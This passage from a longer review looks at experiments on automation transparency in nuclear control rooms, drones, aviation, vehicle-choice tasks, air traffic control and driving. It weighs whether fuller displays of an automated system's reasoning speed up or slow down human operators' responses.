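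That finding makes it less likely that the software alone disconnected the crews. A 2002 experiment with automated procedures supports the same conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning report that more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on participants' situation awareness, workload or handling of failures. This evidence is weaker because most of the participants seem to have been engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews. Neither result directly answers the question about transparency, since both concern how much the automation did, not what the displays showed about it.

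A better experiment would test each kind of automation both with information beside the equipment and with information on separate displays. Skraaning and Jamieson tested component automation only with information beside the components, and agent-oriented automation only with information on separate displays. The missing combinations are component automation shown only on separate displays, and a start-up agent whose current and planned actions appear beside the pumps and valves it operates. Moving the agent's information next to the equipment should restore the benefit if separate displays caused the trouble, but should make little difference if the problem is agent-oriented automation itself.

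Even a well-placed display gives the operator more to follow, so a further comparison is needed to test the load of watching both plant and agent. One crew member could follow the agent while the others watched the plant. If detection then recovered with the separate displays still in place, limited capacity would be the more likely explanation. If it did not, the content of the displays or the crew's habit of relying on them would become a more likely cause.

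Even that design would have to control for staffing across several plant units, the use of overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, all of which the 2009 experiment varied along with transparency. An overview display might have given operators in both conditions some of the same help as the transparent displays, which would make transparency look less useful. The operators were also unfamiliar with plant-wide automation. With more practice, they might have learned when to look at the agent's displays.

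The faults may also have differed. If the 2002 paper describes the component experiments, operators there dealt with malfunctioning automation, and the transparent interface showed the automation. In the agent experiment, operators had to support the software when systems failed. A display of the software's steps would help most if the software made a mistake, and much less if a pump failed and the first sign was a falling pressure elsewhere on the screen.

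### Drones that show what they can do

Two drone experiments are a useful comparison because drones fly by themselves, so they are closer to agents than to interlocks or controllers. Ting Chen, Campbell and colleagues reported the first in *The effect of autonomy transparency in human-robot interactions* (2014) and followed it with a second in 2015. (Ting Chen is not the Chen who proposed the SAT model.) Participants monitored several drones of different types, took manual control to avoid hazards, searched a target area and marked items of interest.

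The more transparent interfaces showed what each drone could do, using both visuals, such as the drone's previous, current or projected flight path, and messages in plain language. In one example, the drone asked the operator to control its altitude and speed and reported that it could follow its flight path without help.

Transparency lowered workload on the NASA-TLX and improved situation awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues also report that operators began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of the items they searched for. These performance results probably come from the 2015 experiment, because the abstract of the 2014 preliminary study mentions only workload and situation awareness. As with the nuclear experiments, the review does not report how many seconds operators saved.

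Both kinds of information could plausibly save time. If the projected path runs into a hazard, the operator can see that a manoeuvre is necessary before the drone gets there. The message about altitude and speed shows which controls the operator is responsible for, so the operator does not have to find out while the hazard is approaching. Both are quick to take in and bear directly on the operator's next action.

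The displays in the nuclear agent experiment mainly described the software's current step, next actions and history. An operator could follow all of this and still not know which part of the plant needed attention. This may explain the contrast better than the difference between components and agents does. It would also explain why feedback about failed equipment helped in the component experiments, since that feedback directed operators to something they had to deal with.

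The drone results count against the broadest claim, that transparency cannot speed up people who supervise agents, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would help a trained crew during a reactor start-up. The drones left some of the flying to the operator, which gave the operator a regular reason to stay involved, while the nuclear software performed the whole sequence unless something failed. Van de Merwe and colleagues list four experiments that used subject-matter experts, a group that includes car drivers as well as nuclear operators and airline pilots, and the drone experiments are not among them. Chen (2016) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Management of multiple heterogeneous unmanned aerial vehicles through capability transparency*, based on trials in Australia and France, that operators became more aware of what the drones could do, but this is again an improvement in understanding,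 not in response time.

### More workload for Army aviators

Army aviators had the opposite experience with workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of them on a computer task with four simultaneous subtasks. The automation estimated the aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. In some sessions the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its behaviour (transparent), and in others it did not (opaque). Vogl and colleagues also varied whether aviators chose to hand over a task or the automation took it. Each aviator completed all four combinations.

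The transparent displays increased workload. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.35, meaning the display accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the relevant variation in workload scores. Aviators also managed the subtasks less efficiently and monitored the system less well. Their comprehension and projection, which transparency is supposed to improve, were better with the opaque display (effect size 0.29).

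Vogl and colleagues' main results cover workload, situation awareness and trust, but not event response times. Worse monitoring could slow responses, but it could also lead to missed events or unnecessary checks, so the experiment does not show that transparency slowed people down. As in the nuclear agent experiment, trained professionals had to follow information about the automation on top of their other work, and they monitored the underlying system less well.

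Aviators also kept a much better understanding of the situation when they handed over tasks voluntarily than when they were forced to, with an effect size of 0.58. They did best overall with the opaque display and voluntary handovers, and worst with the transparent display and forced handovers. An aviator who has just chosen to give up a task already knows what the automation is doing and why, so a display that explains this adds little.

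## What do the studies show when they are taken together?

In most analyses that combine the experiments, transparent displays lead to faster responses and better decisions on average. But the studies are almost evenly split on decision time, and one meta-analysis could not establish an average benefit to performance. The averages also mix tasks in which people sped up with tasks in which they slowed down.

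### Counting results in 17 papers

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for work published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Their search combined terms for automation, transparency and effects on operators, and it returned 1,714 results. After removing 139 duplicates, they screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 1,575 and kept 59 papers, which the lead author read in full. The co-authors independently checked 25 of these.

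Each paper had to be peer-reviewed, concern a safety-critical field, compare degrees of transparency in an experiment, and measure situation awareness, mental workload or performance. Seventeen papers met these criteria, 11 from journals and six from conferences. They contain more than 17 experiments, since there are three in the nuclear paper alone. About half of the papers are military. The oldest dates from 2014, although researchers at Halden had tested similar displays in a control-room simulator about a decade earlier.

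| Operator's task | Papers | Response time | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | Slower in one, faster in two, no difference in one | Better acceptance and rejection of advice in three; no change in workload |
| Supervising automation | 5 | Faster in the nuclear component experiments and with drones | Mostly lower workload and better performance, but not in the nuclear agent experiment |
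| Monitoring only | 6 | No difference in the one paper that measured performance | Mixed results for awareness and workload |

Transparency slowed responses to proposals in the base-defence experiment by Stowers and colleagues, but made no difference in its predecessor by Mercado and colleagues. Two other studies found faster responses. In one of them, a mission that combined a helicopter with drones, participants needed less time to judge whether a proposed plan was valid. These mixed results don't settle how transparency affects decision time. The evidence that it improves decisions is stronger, and none of the six papers found that transparency changed workload.

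Van de Merwe and colleagues see a moderately positive pattern for supervision, except in the nuclear agent experiment and a small task in which participants supervised a robot in a maze. In the maze task, more transparency raised workload without improving awareness or performance. There is little evidence on pure monitoring. In one experiment with a robotic squad member, fuller displays improved understanding and anticipation, but participants' eyes rested on the display for longer. In another, workload fell when an automated wingman announced that it would support the pilot. The only monitoring paper that measured performance found no difference in target detection or in the time participants took to identify and assess events.

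A count like this weights every paper equally, regardless of the size of the experiment or the effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not do much better, because some papers reported full statistics and others almost none.

### Averaging over many tasks

A meta-analysis converts the studies' results to a common scale and averages them. The scale is often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two conditions' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

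Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of transparency in 2023. It covered 81 studies, according to *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi's 2023 slides on her doctoral work. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which Wickens also co-wrote, summarises the findings as a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

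With a medium benefit, the average response times of two groups using different displays lie about half a standard deviation apart, so individual times still overlap considerably. If the times are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with the faster display would take longer than a randomly chosen person with the slower one about 36 per cent of the time. A medium benefit also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds, since half a standard deviation might be one second in a quick task and ten in a slow one.

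The meta-analysis covers both normal operation and automation failures. But the 2025 summary gives one effect size for speed and one for accuracy for both situations combined, so it doesn't establish that people respond faster when the automation fails. Someone who relies more on the automation may accept a good plan sooner but take longer to notice a failure.

In her slides, Rajabiyazdi describes the statistical claims of Sargent and colleagues as partial and their basis for comparing studies as unspecified. For her own meta-analysis, she found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. She grouped the comparisons by whether the fuller display added one, two, or more than two types of information about the automation, to avoid averaging a display that adds only a status indicator with one that also adds an explanation and a forecast.

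In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten comparable studies in one analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She found little evidence that transparency is a principle designers can apply generally.

The two meta-analyses contradict each other less than they seem to. Rajabiyazdi's did not establish a benefit, but its ten studies had varied results, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether there is one. Its outcome was also task performance in general, not response time. Her slides say that work remains, including a check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Still, if the benefit were large and dependable across tasks, ten comparable studies should have had a fair chance of showing it.

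### Pooling the Australian vehicle experiments

The Recommender experiments avoid much of this problem because they share a task and similar displays. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six of them, four earlier and two new. They calculated the difference in results between the fuller and the leaner display in each experiment, then gave more weight to the experiments that had measured it more precisely. Their random-effects model allows the true difference to vary between experiments.

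Only five of the six studies contribute to the estimate for decision time, because the sixth controlled how long participants had to decide. The sixth is most likely the experiment in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, where participants decided after either 25 or 12 seconds.

On average, people made correct decisions significantly faster with the fuller display, which also lowered their workload and raised their trust. Tatasciore and colleagues plot the average time saving in a chart but do not give the number of seconds in the text. Their individual results range from no significant difference to a saving of 4.5 seconds.

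The two new experiments also gave different results. In the first, 73 students saw the leaner and fuller displays in random order, and decision times did not differ significantly. In the second, 88 students used each display for a separate block of 50 missions, and decisions were faster with the fuller one, though the effect was small (d = 0.27). The first experiment had also given participants six seconds to look over each mission's weights and hazards before the advice appeared. They may have done some of the work before timing began, leaving less time for the fuller display to save.

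Practice also seems to matter. Tatasciore and colleagues compared students who used the leaner or the fuller display in their first block and found no difference in decision time. Among students who used one of these displays in their third and last block, those with the fuller display decided faster (d = 0.66). Each comparison involves only about 58 people, and by the last block everyone had used other versions of the display. But the results fit the idea that people have to learn to read a fuller display before it saves them time. The pooled average combines results from both stages.

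Across the six experiments, the fuller display helped participants accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The average response time is based on correct decisions, most of which are acceptances. In the 2024 experiment, about four in five correct decisions were acceptances of good advice, calculated from the rates it reports. The pooled time saving is therefore weak evidence of how long people need to catch an error.

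People can also decide faster because they check the automation less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, a 2023 vehicle experiment, more transparency reduced decision time and checking of the automation, without making decisions more accurate.

The pooled result is good evidence that students choosing between two vehicles usually decide faster with the fuller display, at least after some practice. It comes from one task and largely one research group, and repeating that task cannot show whether fuller displays also speed up decisions on a ship's bridge or in a control room.

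### What the pooled results leave out

Combining different kinds of response time makes the evidence that transparency speeds up responses look more one-sided than it is. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who count responses to proposals and to other events together, report a moderately positive relation between transparency and response times. The table lists four papers with faster responses, one with slower responses and two with no difference. But two of the four faster results, from the nuclear component and drone experiments, are event response times. Counting only decision times leaves two papers with faster responses and one with slower responses.

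Event response time can leave out the time spent reading, which decision time includes. An average over the two measures therefore depends on how many experiments used each one, and it does not describe any operator's response time.

The effects of individual display elements are also hard to separate. In all 17 papers in the review, each fuller display kept what the leaner one showed and added to it. In the Recommender experiments, the additions included graphs, hazard symbols and corrections, all introduced at once. Suppose the graphs save two seconds and the labels add one. The experiment would show a net saving of one second, and a designer would have no reason to remove the labels. Pooling ten such experiments would give a more precise estimate for the whole package, but it still wouldn't show how much time the labels add.

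*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a more recent vehicle study, notes that earlier experiments also combined the additional information with a recommended decision, which could encourage people to follow the automation. Those experiments therefore could not show whether the information would be just as useful to someone deciding without a recommendation. The study aimed to separate the effect of the information from that of the recommendation.

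A finding of "no difference" deserves less weight when the sample is small. The papers in the review had between 10 and 176 participants. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 people, each using both displays, for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43 on accuracy. With 10 people in the same design, the chance would be about 23 per cent, so the experiment would usually miss a real effect of that size, whether accuracy rose or fell. Small experiments that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because with so few people only a large difference reaches significance.

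Twelve of the 17 papers (71 per cent) tested people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Four tested experts, and one did not report its participants' expertise. In two of the four expert papers, though, the experts were ordinary car drivers. Of the other two, one tested airline pilots and one tested licensed nuclear operators.

It isn't clear which way the shortage of experts biases the results. A novice may be slow to read an unfamiliar display but has more to gain from a calculation that an expert could do unaided. An expert may recognize the important item at once, or may have a working routine that the new display interrupts. Skraaning and Jamieson found both a benefit and a loss among licensed crews in their nuclear experiments. In an experiment too recent for the review, Army aviators reported more workload with transparent displays. Testing more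 experts would make the evidence more relevant, but there is little reason to expect consistent results.

### How a benefit on average can include a cost

Transparency could speed people up on average and still slow them down in some tasks, however precisely the average is measured. Suppose fuller displays save an average of one second across a wide range of tasks, and the true savings are normally distributed between tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 95 per cent of tasks would then fall between roughly two seconds slower and four seconds faster, and the fuller display would make people slower in about a quarter of all tasks.

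The invented figures illustrate the difference between a confidence interval and a prediction interval. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average effect, and it shrinks as they add experiments. A prediction interval shows the range of effects to expect in a new task. Its width depends mainly on how much tasks really differ, so it stays wide even as researchers add experiments. Rajabiyazdi's slides recommend the prediction interval for predicting what will happen when someone makes a new system transparent.

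The slower responses in the base-defence experiment are compatible with a medium average benefit to speed across 81 studies. They could be due to chance, or equally to a task in which reading the display added more work than the display saved. An average cannot distinguish these explanations; that requires experiments that add one kind of information at a time and measure the same interval each time.

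## Does analytical information account for the extra time?

Analytical information probably adds time when operators have to check it and cannot see how the system arrived at it. The evidence does not support the broader claim that inferences in themselves slow people down. In the most relevant experiment, students were slowest when the display showed only the system's final scores, and about four seconds faster when it also showed how the system had calculated them.

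### The hypothesis and its predictions

The hypothesis is that operators can take in a detected object at a glance but need time to evaluate an inference. A marker on a radar screen shows that there is a ship at that spot, and the operator doesn't need to interpret it further. If the display labels the ship as the greatest risk, the operator has to read the label, relate it to the course and speed of both ships, and decide whether the judgement is right. On this view, analytical information accounts for the extra time that operators take with some transparent displays, and detection information adds almost none.

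Professionals do check inferences in this way. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers watched two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic on a display that marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. Hawk had marked one aircraft because a faster one was behind it. A controller noted that the gap was closing at 12 knots, "basically nothing", and concluded that the slower aircraft had never mattered. The controller was checking Hawk's judgement that the aircraft was relevant, not its ability to detect the aircraft. Because the sessions collected comments, they show that controllers question inferences but not how long this takes.

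Some designers already rely on a similar assumption. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes that, to avoid overload during live operations, controllers normally see only instructions ready to issue and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. They can call up the reasoning when they want it. Prototypes of the display exist, but its effectiveness has not yet been tested with controllers.

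If the hypothesis is right, adding detections alone should hardly change decision time, while adding inferences should lengthen it, and more inferences should lengthen it further. The delay should grow when operators have a good reason to check what they read, such as a system that is often wrong, and shrink when they accept it.

An operator can see one detection marker quickly but may need time to search through forty. *Augmented Visual Feedback* (Eisma, Borst and colleagues, 2020) cites a warning that displaying everything an operator might need can make the necessary information impossible to find. A display with forty detections and one inference could therefore be slow because of the detections.

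### A simple account of the time

The hypothesis counts the time that analytical information adds, but this information can also save time. A simple account includes both:

**Change in decision time = reading + checking − searching − calculating**

The operator needs time to read the new items and check them against the evidence, but saves time by no longer having to search for the relevant objects or do the calculations. The display slows the operator down if the added time exceeds the time saved.

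The figures in this example are invented. An operator has to choose between two vehicles. Without any analysis on the display, the operator spends 6 seconds finding the hazards on each route, 8 seconds adding up their effects and 2 seconds choosing.

| Display and what the operator does | Reading | Searching | Calculating | Comparing | Choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 0 s | 6 s | 8 s | 0 s | 2 s | 16 s |
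| Final scores, accepted without checking | 2 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| Final scores, checked | 2 s | 6 s | 8 s | 2 s | 2 s | 20 s |
| Final scores with calculations, checked | 4 s | 6 s | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s | 14 s |

Seeing only the final scores saves the operator 12 seconds if they go unchecked, but adds 4 seconds if the operator checks them, because checking means doing all the original work and then comparing the answers. When the display also includes the calculation, the operator spends 2 more seconds reading but avoids 8 seconds of arithmetic.

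The account is a simplification, because people can search while they read and can stop checking as soon as they find a mistake. It can also explain almost any result after the fact, since a longer response time could always be attributed to more checking and a shorter one to more time saved. To test it, an experimenter has to measure the parts separately or vary one of them.

### Final scores without the calculation took longest

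*Deciphering Automation Transparency* provides the best available test. In the study, 142 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles on 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds per mission. The system recommended a vehicle on half of the missions, and its recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time.

Each student used one of three displays. All three showed the map, the vehicles' original scores, the hazards and the weights, and the first showed nothing else. The scores-only display also showed the system's final scores as bar graphs and had larger table rows for the scores with more weight. The calculations display had all of this, repeated the original scores, and added a symbol for each hazard the system had counted and the number it had added or subtracted.

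| Display | Students | Mean time for correct decisions | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added information | 46 | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Scores only | 48 | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Scores with calculations | 48 | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

Students with the scores-only display took 5.7 seconds longer than those with no added information. This fits the hypothesis, because a final score is an inference. But students with the calculations display took 4.2 seconds less than those with scores only, a large difference (d = 0.80), even though they had more to read. If each added inference simply took more time to read and check, the calculations display should have been the slowest.

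The scores-only group is unlikely to have contained slower people by chance. All the students first practised without added information or recommendations. They took 17.5 seconds on average to make correct decisions, and the three groups did not differ significantly. During the experiment itself, the students without added information were faster than this average, as expected after practice, while those with scores only were slower.

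The comparison between the calculations display and no added information is less certain. The paper does not report a direct test of the 1.5-second difference. A 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes and the spread of the times, runs from about 0.8 seconds faster to 3.8 seconds slower with the calculations. The calculations display may therefore have added no time, or a few seconds.

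According to the abstract, more additional information "led to faster decisions". This is true only of adding calculations to final scores. Correct decisions took an average of 17.8 seconds in the two groups with added information combined, significantly longer than the 14.2 seconds without it. Someone who read only the abstract could conclude that adding the system's scores to a bare display would save time, when it actually caused the largest slowdown in the experiment. The paper's list of key points is more precise, attributing the faster decisions to high compared with medium information.

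### Why was the fuller display faster?

As with the 2023 result, the researchers credit the display's simple graphical symbols. This could explain why the extra symbols took little time to read, but not why students were faster than with scores only, since the scores-only display was also graphical and had fewer items.

A better explanation is that the calculations saved students from redoing the arithmetic, and their judgements of the system's accuracy support this. After choosing a vehicle, students in both groups with added information judged whether that information was accurate. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the displays. Students with the calculations were faster but judged accuracy about as well, so their speed probably did not come from careless checking.

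The saving is almost the same as the 4.5 seconds that Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023, when both groups also had to judge accuracy. In that experiment, the fuller display had a green outline that could have helped people choose without reading the numbers. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes no such outline on its calculations display, and the saving was still 4.2 seconds, so the outline is unlikely to explain most of the earlier result.

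Neither experiment recorded what people looked at, so it is still unclear how they saved the time. An experimenter could find out by showing the same calculation either in symbols or in sentences. If the benefit comes from simple graphics, most of it should disappear with sentences. If it comes from avoiding the arithmetic, much of it should remain, apart from the time needed to read the words.

### Only some students had to check the information

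The three groups in the 2025 experiment also had different tasks. Students with no added information chose a vehicle and then waited through a three-second countdown. The other students had those three seconds to mark the information as accurate or inaccurate, and later found out whether they were right.

Three seconds is not enough to find the hazards and redo the sums, and a black screen had already replaced the map. Students who wanted to answer correctly had to check the information before they chose a vehicle, while they were being timed. The researchers also think that most of the checking happened then. As in 2023, answering the question required more checking than choosing a vehicle, because some of the system's mistakes were too small to change which vehicle was better. The extra question may therefore account for some of the 5.7 seconds that the final scores seemed to add.

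Other experiments with this task suggest that the question matters a great deal. Three experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues did not include it. The full display saved 1.0 second in the 2024 experiment. In the two published in 2025, the full display made no significant difference in one and saved time in the other. The lean displays in all three showed no final scores, so they were close to the display with no added information.

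In these three experiments, adding nearly all of the system's analysis to a lean display did not measurably slow people down. This is evidence against the idea that people always take longer when they have inferences to read. However, differences from the 2025 experiment limit the comparison. Participants had 24 to 30 seconds per decision instead of 60, and each participant used both displays. The full displays also labelled one vehicle "better" on each score, so participants could have used the labels and skipped much of the analysis.

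The most important missing comparison is a display that showed final scores without calculations or an accuracy question, which none of these experiments tested. If people still took almost six seconds longer with this display than without the scores, the hypothesis would have strong support. If the delay disappeared, the obligation to check would be the likely cause.

The effect of the recommendations also suggests that the amount of checking can vary while the display stays the same. Judging from the reported averages and effect sizes, students with no added information took about 14 seconds with or without a recommendation, while those with the calculations display took roughly 15 seconds with a recommendation and 17 without one. The calculations display therefore added perhaps a second when the system recommended a vehicle, which is the only case the researchers count as transparency.

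This pattern is uncertain, because the effect of the added information did not differ significantly between missions with and without recommendations (p = 0.09). But other results also suggest that students studied the information more closely when they had to decide without recommendations. They judged its accuracy slightly better (94 per cent compared with 93), and added information raised their workload significantly only then. The researchers explain this with models of supervisory monitoring, in which people examine information more closely when they expect it to be more useful for the task.

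When students received a recommendation, those who also had added information chose the right vehicle on 91 per cent of missions, significantly more often than those without it. Without a recommendation, students with added information took longer and reported more workload, but were not significantly more accurate.

### Conflict displays in air traffic control

Someone could still defend the hypothesis by classifying the calculations differently. A vehicle's original travel time and the hazards on its path are inputs the system took from the map, so they are closer to detection information, while the final score is an inference. On this reading, participants responded faster with the calculations display than with the scores-only display because it added detections to an inference that was hard to check.

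The 2025 experiment cannot rule this out, because it added the inputs and the corrections at the same time. The system could also make two kinds of error. It could fail to detect a hazard, or it could count the hazard but add the wrong number, which is an error of analysis. An experiment has to vary the two kinds of information separately to show which one adds time.

In an experiment on air traffic conflicts, Eisma and colleagues showed 24 engineering students still images of two aircraft on converging paths, for 10 seconds each. The students pressed the space bar if they thought the aircraft were in conflict. A line in front of each aircraft showed how far it would fly in one minute, but any collision was five minutes away, so the students had to extend the lines in their heads. They also had to allow for the aircraft's different speeds.

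One group also saw a solution space diagram around one of the aircraft. The diagram marked a red no-go zone, calculated from the movements of both aircraft. If the tip of the aircraft's speed line was inside the zone, there was a conflict. Both groups saw the same detection information (positions and speed lines), so only the analytical information differed.

The analysis added by the diagram cut students' average time to detect a conflict by almost half, from 4.6 seconds to 2.5. Students with the diagram also found more of the conflicts, 93 per cent compared with 79, and rated the task as much easier.

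This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take in detected objects quickly and inferences slowly. The red zone is calculated, but most students could use it by looking at a single point. People can take in an inference as quickly as a detected object if the display turns it into a simple visual test.

Some students misread the diagram even though its test was simple. In six of the images without a conflict, the speed line crossed the red zone but its tip was outside. Between 27 and 36 per cent of the students with the diagram wrongly reported a conflict in these images. The diagram was always right, but it did not significantly reduce false alarms overall. The response times include only conflicts that students detected correctly, so they leave out the cases in which students misread the diagram.

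Eye tracking showed that students with the diagram spent 57 per cent of their looking time on the aircraft that had it, compared with 29 per cent in the other group. They looked at the second aircraft about half as much as the other group did, and also looked less at the paths between the aircraft and the point where these would cross. One would expect this if the diagram saved them from searching and calculating.

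This result would also be expected if participants did not check the diagram. They had little reason to check it, because nobody told them it might be wrong and they did not have to judge its accuracy. The experiment shows how much time an inference can save when people accept it, while the 2025 vehicle experiment required people to check. The difference between the two results therefore fits the time account better than it fits the hypothesis, although the tasks and displays also differed and the conflict experiment was small.

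*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes a larger project, in which a total of 35 working controllers took part in two field studies of a system that suggested solutions to conflicts. The researchers compared a simple vector, a graphical diagram, and the diagram with text. Comparing the last two is a good way to measure the effect of adding text. But the researchers did not vary detection information separately from analytical information, so the studies cannot show which of the two takes more time.

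The nuclear component experiments came closer, since the second added the cause of a failure to the feedback, but they don't show how much time the cause added or saved. The radar screens designed by van de Merwe and colleagues have a similar limitation. Comparing the first two screens could measure the effect of the analysis, but the full set of detections appears only on the third, which already includes the analysis. If the detections added no time, they may be quick to take in, or the coloured markings may have already directed the supervisor to the two vessels that mattered. The same group published an experiment with navigators in 2024, which this discussion does not draw on.

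### What would a decisive experiment need?

A decisive experiment would need four displays, all with the same raw picture and the same proposed plan:

| | No analytical information | Analytical information |
|---|---|---|
| **No detection information** | Plan only | Plan and the system's risk judgements |
| **Detection information** | Plan and marks on everything the system has detected | Plan, marks and risk judgements |

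Operators would need to see the raw radar picture in every condition, because otherwise those without the system's detections would have nothing to check the plan against. The detections would show what the system had picked up in that picture. The detections and inferences should also be similar in number, size and format. If the detections were symbols and the inferences were paragraphs, differences in response time would mostly reflect the time needed to read the paragraphs.

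The hypothesis and the time account predict different results. If inferences are slow in themselves, the analysis should add about the same amount of time with or without the detections, and the detections should add almost none. If the delay comes from reconstructing the evidence, the analysis should add the most time when the detections are missing. Adding the detections should then make people faster, even though they have more to look at.

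The experimenter should also vary whether participants have to judge the accuracy of the information. Half of the participants would only accept or reject the plan. The other half, including those who saw only the plan, would also judge whether it was based on a correct picture of the traffic. Everyone in that half would then have the extra work, however little their display showed. If the analysis slowed only the people who had to make this judgment, the obligation to check would explain the delay.

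The system would have to make both kinds of mistake, sometimes missing a vessel and sometimes detecting every vessel but misjudging the risk. If it made only analytical mistakes, participants would soon learn to check the analysis and ignore the detections, and the result would depend on that habit.

Decision time alone would not distinguish time spent reading from time spent checking. Both *Deciphering Automation Transparency* and Gegoff and colleagues recommend eye tracking, or a display that hides each piece of information until the participant uncovers it. Either method could show whether people read an inference once and moved on, or went back and forth between it and the evidence. Uncovering information itself takes time, so eye tracking would be better for measuring a delay. The experimenter should report the times of both wrong and correct decisions, and how they change with practice.

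The ship research already offers suitable material in the 70 traffic situations that Van de Merwe and colleagues developed in a desktop simulator. Experienced navigators reviewed the situations for realism and complexity. They include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and situations without a collision risk. In the simpler ones, the ship can turn in any direction, while in the complex ones other vessels or obstacles limit its choices. Complex situations take more work to figure out without the analysis, so according to the time account, the analysis should save more time there. The analysis may also give a careful supervisor more to check in complex situations, so the experimenter would have to vary the duty to check as well.

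The experiment would also have to be large. In the 2025 vehicle experiment, the standard deviation of people's average times was about five or six seconds. With that much variation, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 220 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 1.5 seconds. The 2025 experiment had 46 to 48 in each group. Fewer people would be enough if everyone used all four displays, but what they learned from one display might then affect how they used the next. For example, a participant who has used the display with detections may keep looking for those vessels after the marks disappear, so the order of the displays would have to vary between participants.

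## How do layout, timing and choice change the time cost?

The same explanation can take more or less time depending on its format, where it appears and when the operator has to read it. The evidence on format and placement is thin, and some of it is second-hand. Choice has been better tested. When students could choose whether to see a fuller display, they asked for it on fewer than half of their missions, and they were not reliably faster or more accurate than with a fixed display.

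### Words, numbers and symbols

Format mainly affects reading time. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey) cites a 1991 paper on head-up displays for car navigation, in which people in fast-changing scenarios responded to icons in about a third of the time they needed for letters and numbers. Icons only save time if people already know what they mean. A broken-down car is easy to draw, but there is no familiar symbol for "the search will probably be short", the kind of assumption that the base-defence display showed as sentences.

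How much a faster format matters depends on what else the operator has to do. In an invented example, a display has three items, and each takes 0.5 seconds to read as an icon or 1.5 seconds as a phrase. The icons save three seconds, which matters a lot to a driver who has seven seconds to avoid a collision, but much less to someone who then spends 15 seconds checking the system's arithmetic.

Daronnat and colleagues also compared descriptive explanations, which give people information for their own decision, with prescriptive ones, which steer them towards a choice the system has already made. In an online game, 180 participants defended cities against missiles, some of which were going to miss anyway. Each participant used one of six displays and played both with and without an aiming agent that made the right decision 80 per cent of the time.

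Without the aiming agent, two descriptive displays each raised the share of participants' hits that were real threats by 5 percentage points compared with playing unaided. One display numbered the missiles by priority and the other drew their projected paths. A prescriptive display, which drew a line through the targets in the agent's preferred order, lowered the share of threats that participants shot down by 9 points. This surprised Daronnat and colleagues, who had thought the line was quicker to act on than the numbers.

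The experiment did not measure decision time. Three missiles appeared every four or five seconds, so a display that took long to read would probably have reduced the number of hits. A display that directed people to the wrong target would probably have done the same, so either problem could explain the line's poor result.

The two labels are also debatable. Daronnat and colleagues classified the priority numbers as descriptive, although the numbers indicate what to shoot first, and the red and green shapes as prescriptive, although the shapes only distinguish threats from harmless missiles. In one sentence of their discussion they even favour prescriptive explanations, which contradicts their abstract and conclusion. The experiment is better evidence about the six displays it tested than about two general types of explanation. It also shows that a number can be a good format when it saves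 the player from making a comparison.

### Beside the evidence or on a separate display

The placement of information affects response time most when operators check what they read. Suppose looking at a second screen and back takes one second. Reading a summary there once and accepting it without checking adds only that second, but comparing six figures with the main display, one at a time, adds six.

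*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026) summarises the most direct evidence on placement, which comes from earlier driving research. (Neither Chen is the one who proposed the SAT model.) An augmented-reality head-up display projects graphics onto the driver's view of the road. Compared with a screen in the centre console, it keeps drivers' eyes closer to the road and lets them take in information faster. In one experiment, people also drove better when a warning icon moved with the hazard it referred to.

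However, graphics in the driver's main view can cover a hazard, and another earlier study found that some drivers kept looking at them in an emergency instead of at the danger. Moving an explanation from the console to the windscreen saves the driver a glance at the console, but it can also distract them from the road.

A separate panel is not necessarily slow either. In the Recommender experiments, the bar graphs had their own panel beside the map, on the same monitor, and students were often faster with them. The graphs repeated the map's hazard symbols, so the two were easy to match. Each mission was also a self-contained problem, so students missed nothing on the map while they looked at the graphs. A nuclear plant keeps changing while its operators read, which may be why the separate displays in the agent experiment did more harm. None of these experiments compared response times for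 the same explanation in the main display and in a separate one.

### Showing a message in stages

The 2026 driving experiment concerned takeover requests, which prompt the driver to take control of a car that has been driving itself. Each request had three parts. The "what" part was the prompt to take over, the "why" part was the cause, such as a broken-down vehicle ahead, and the "how" part was a recommended manoeuvre, such as changing lanes to the right.

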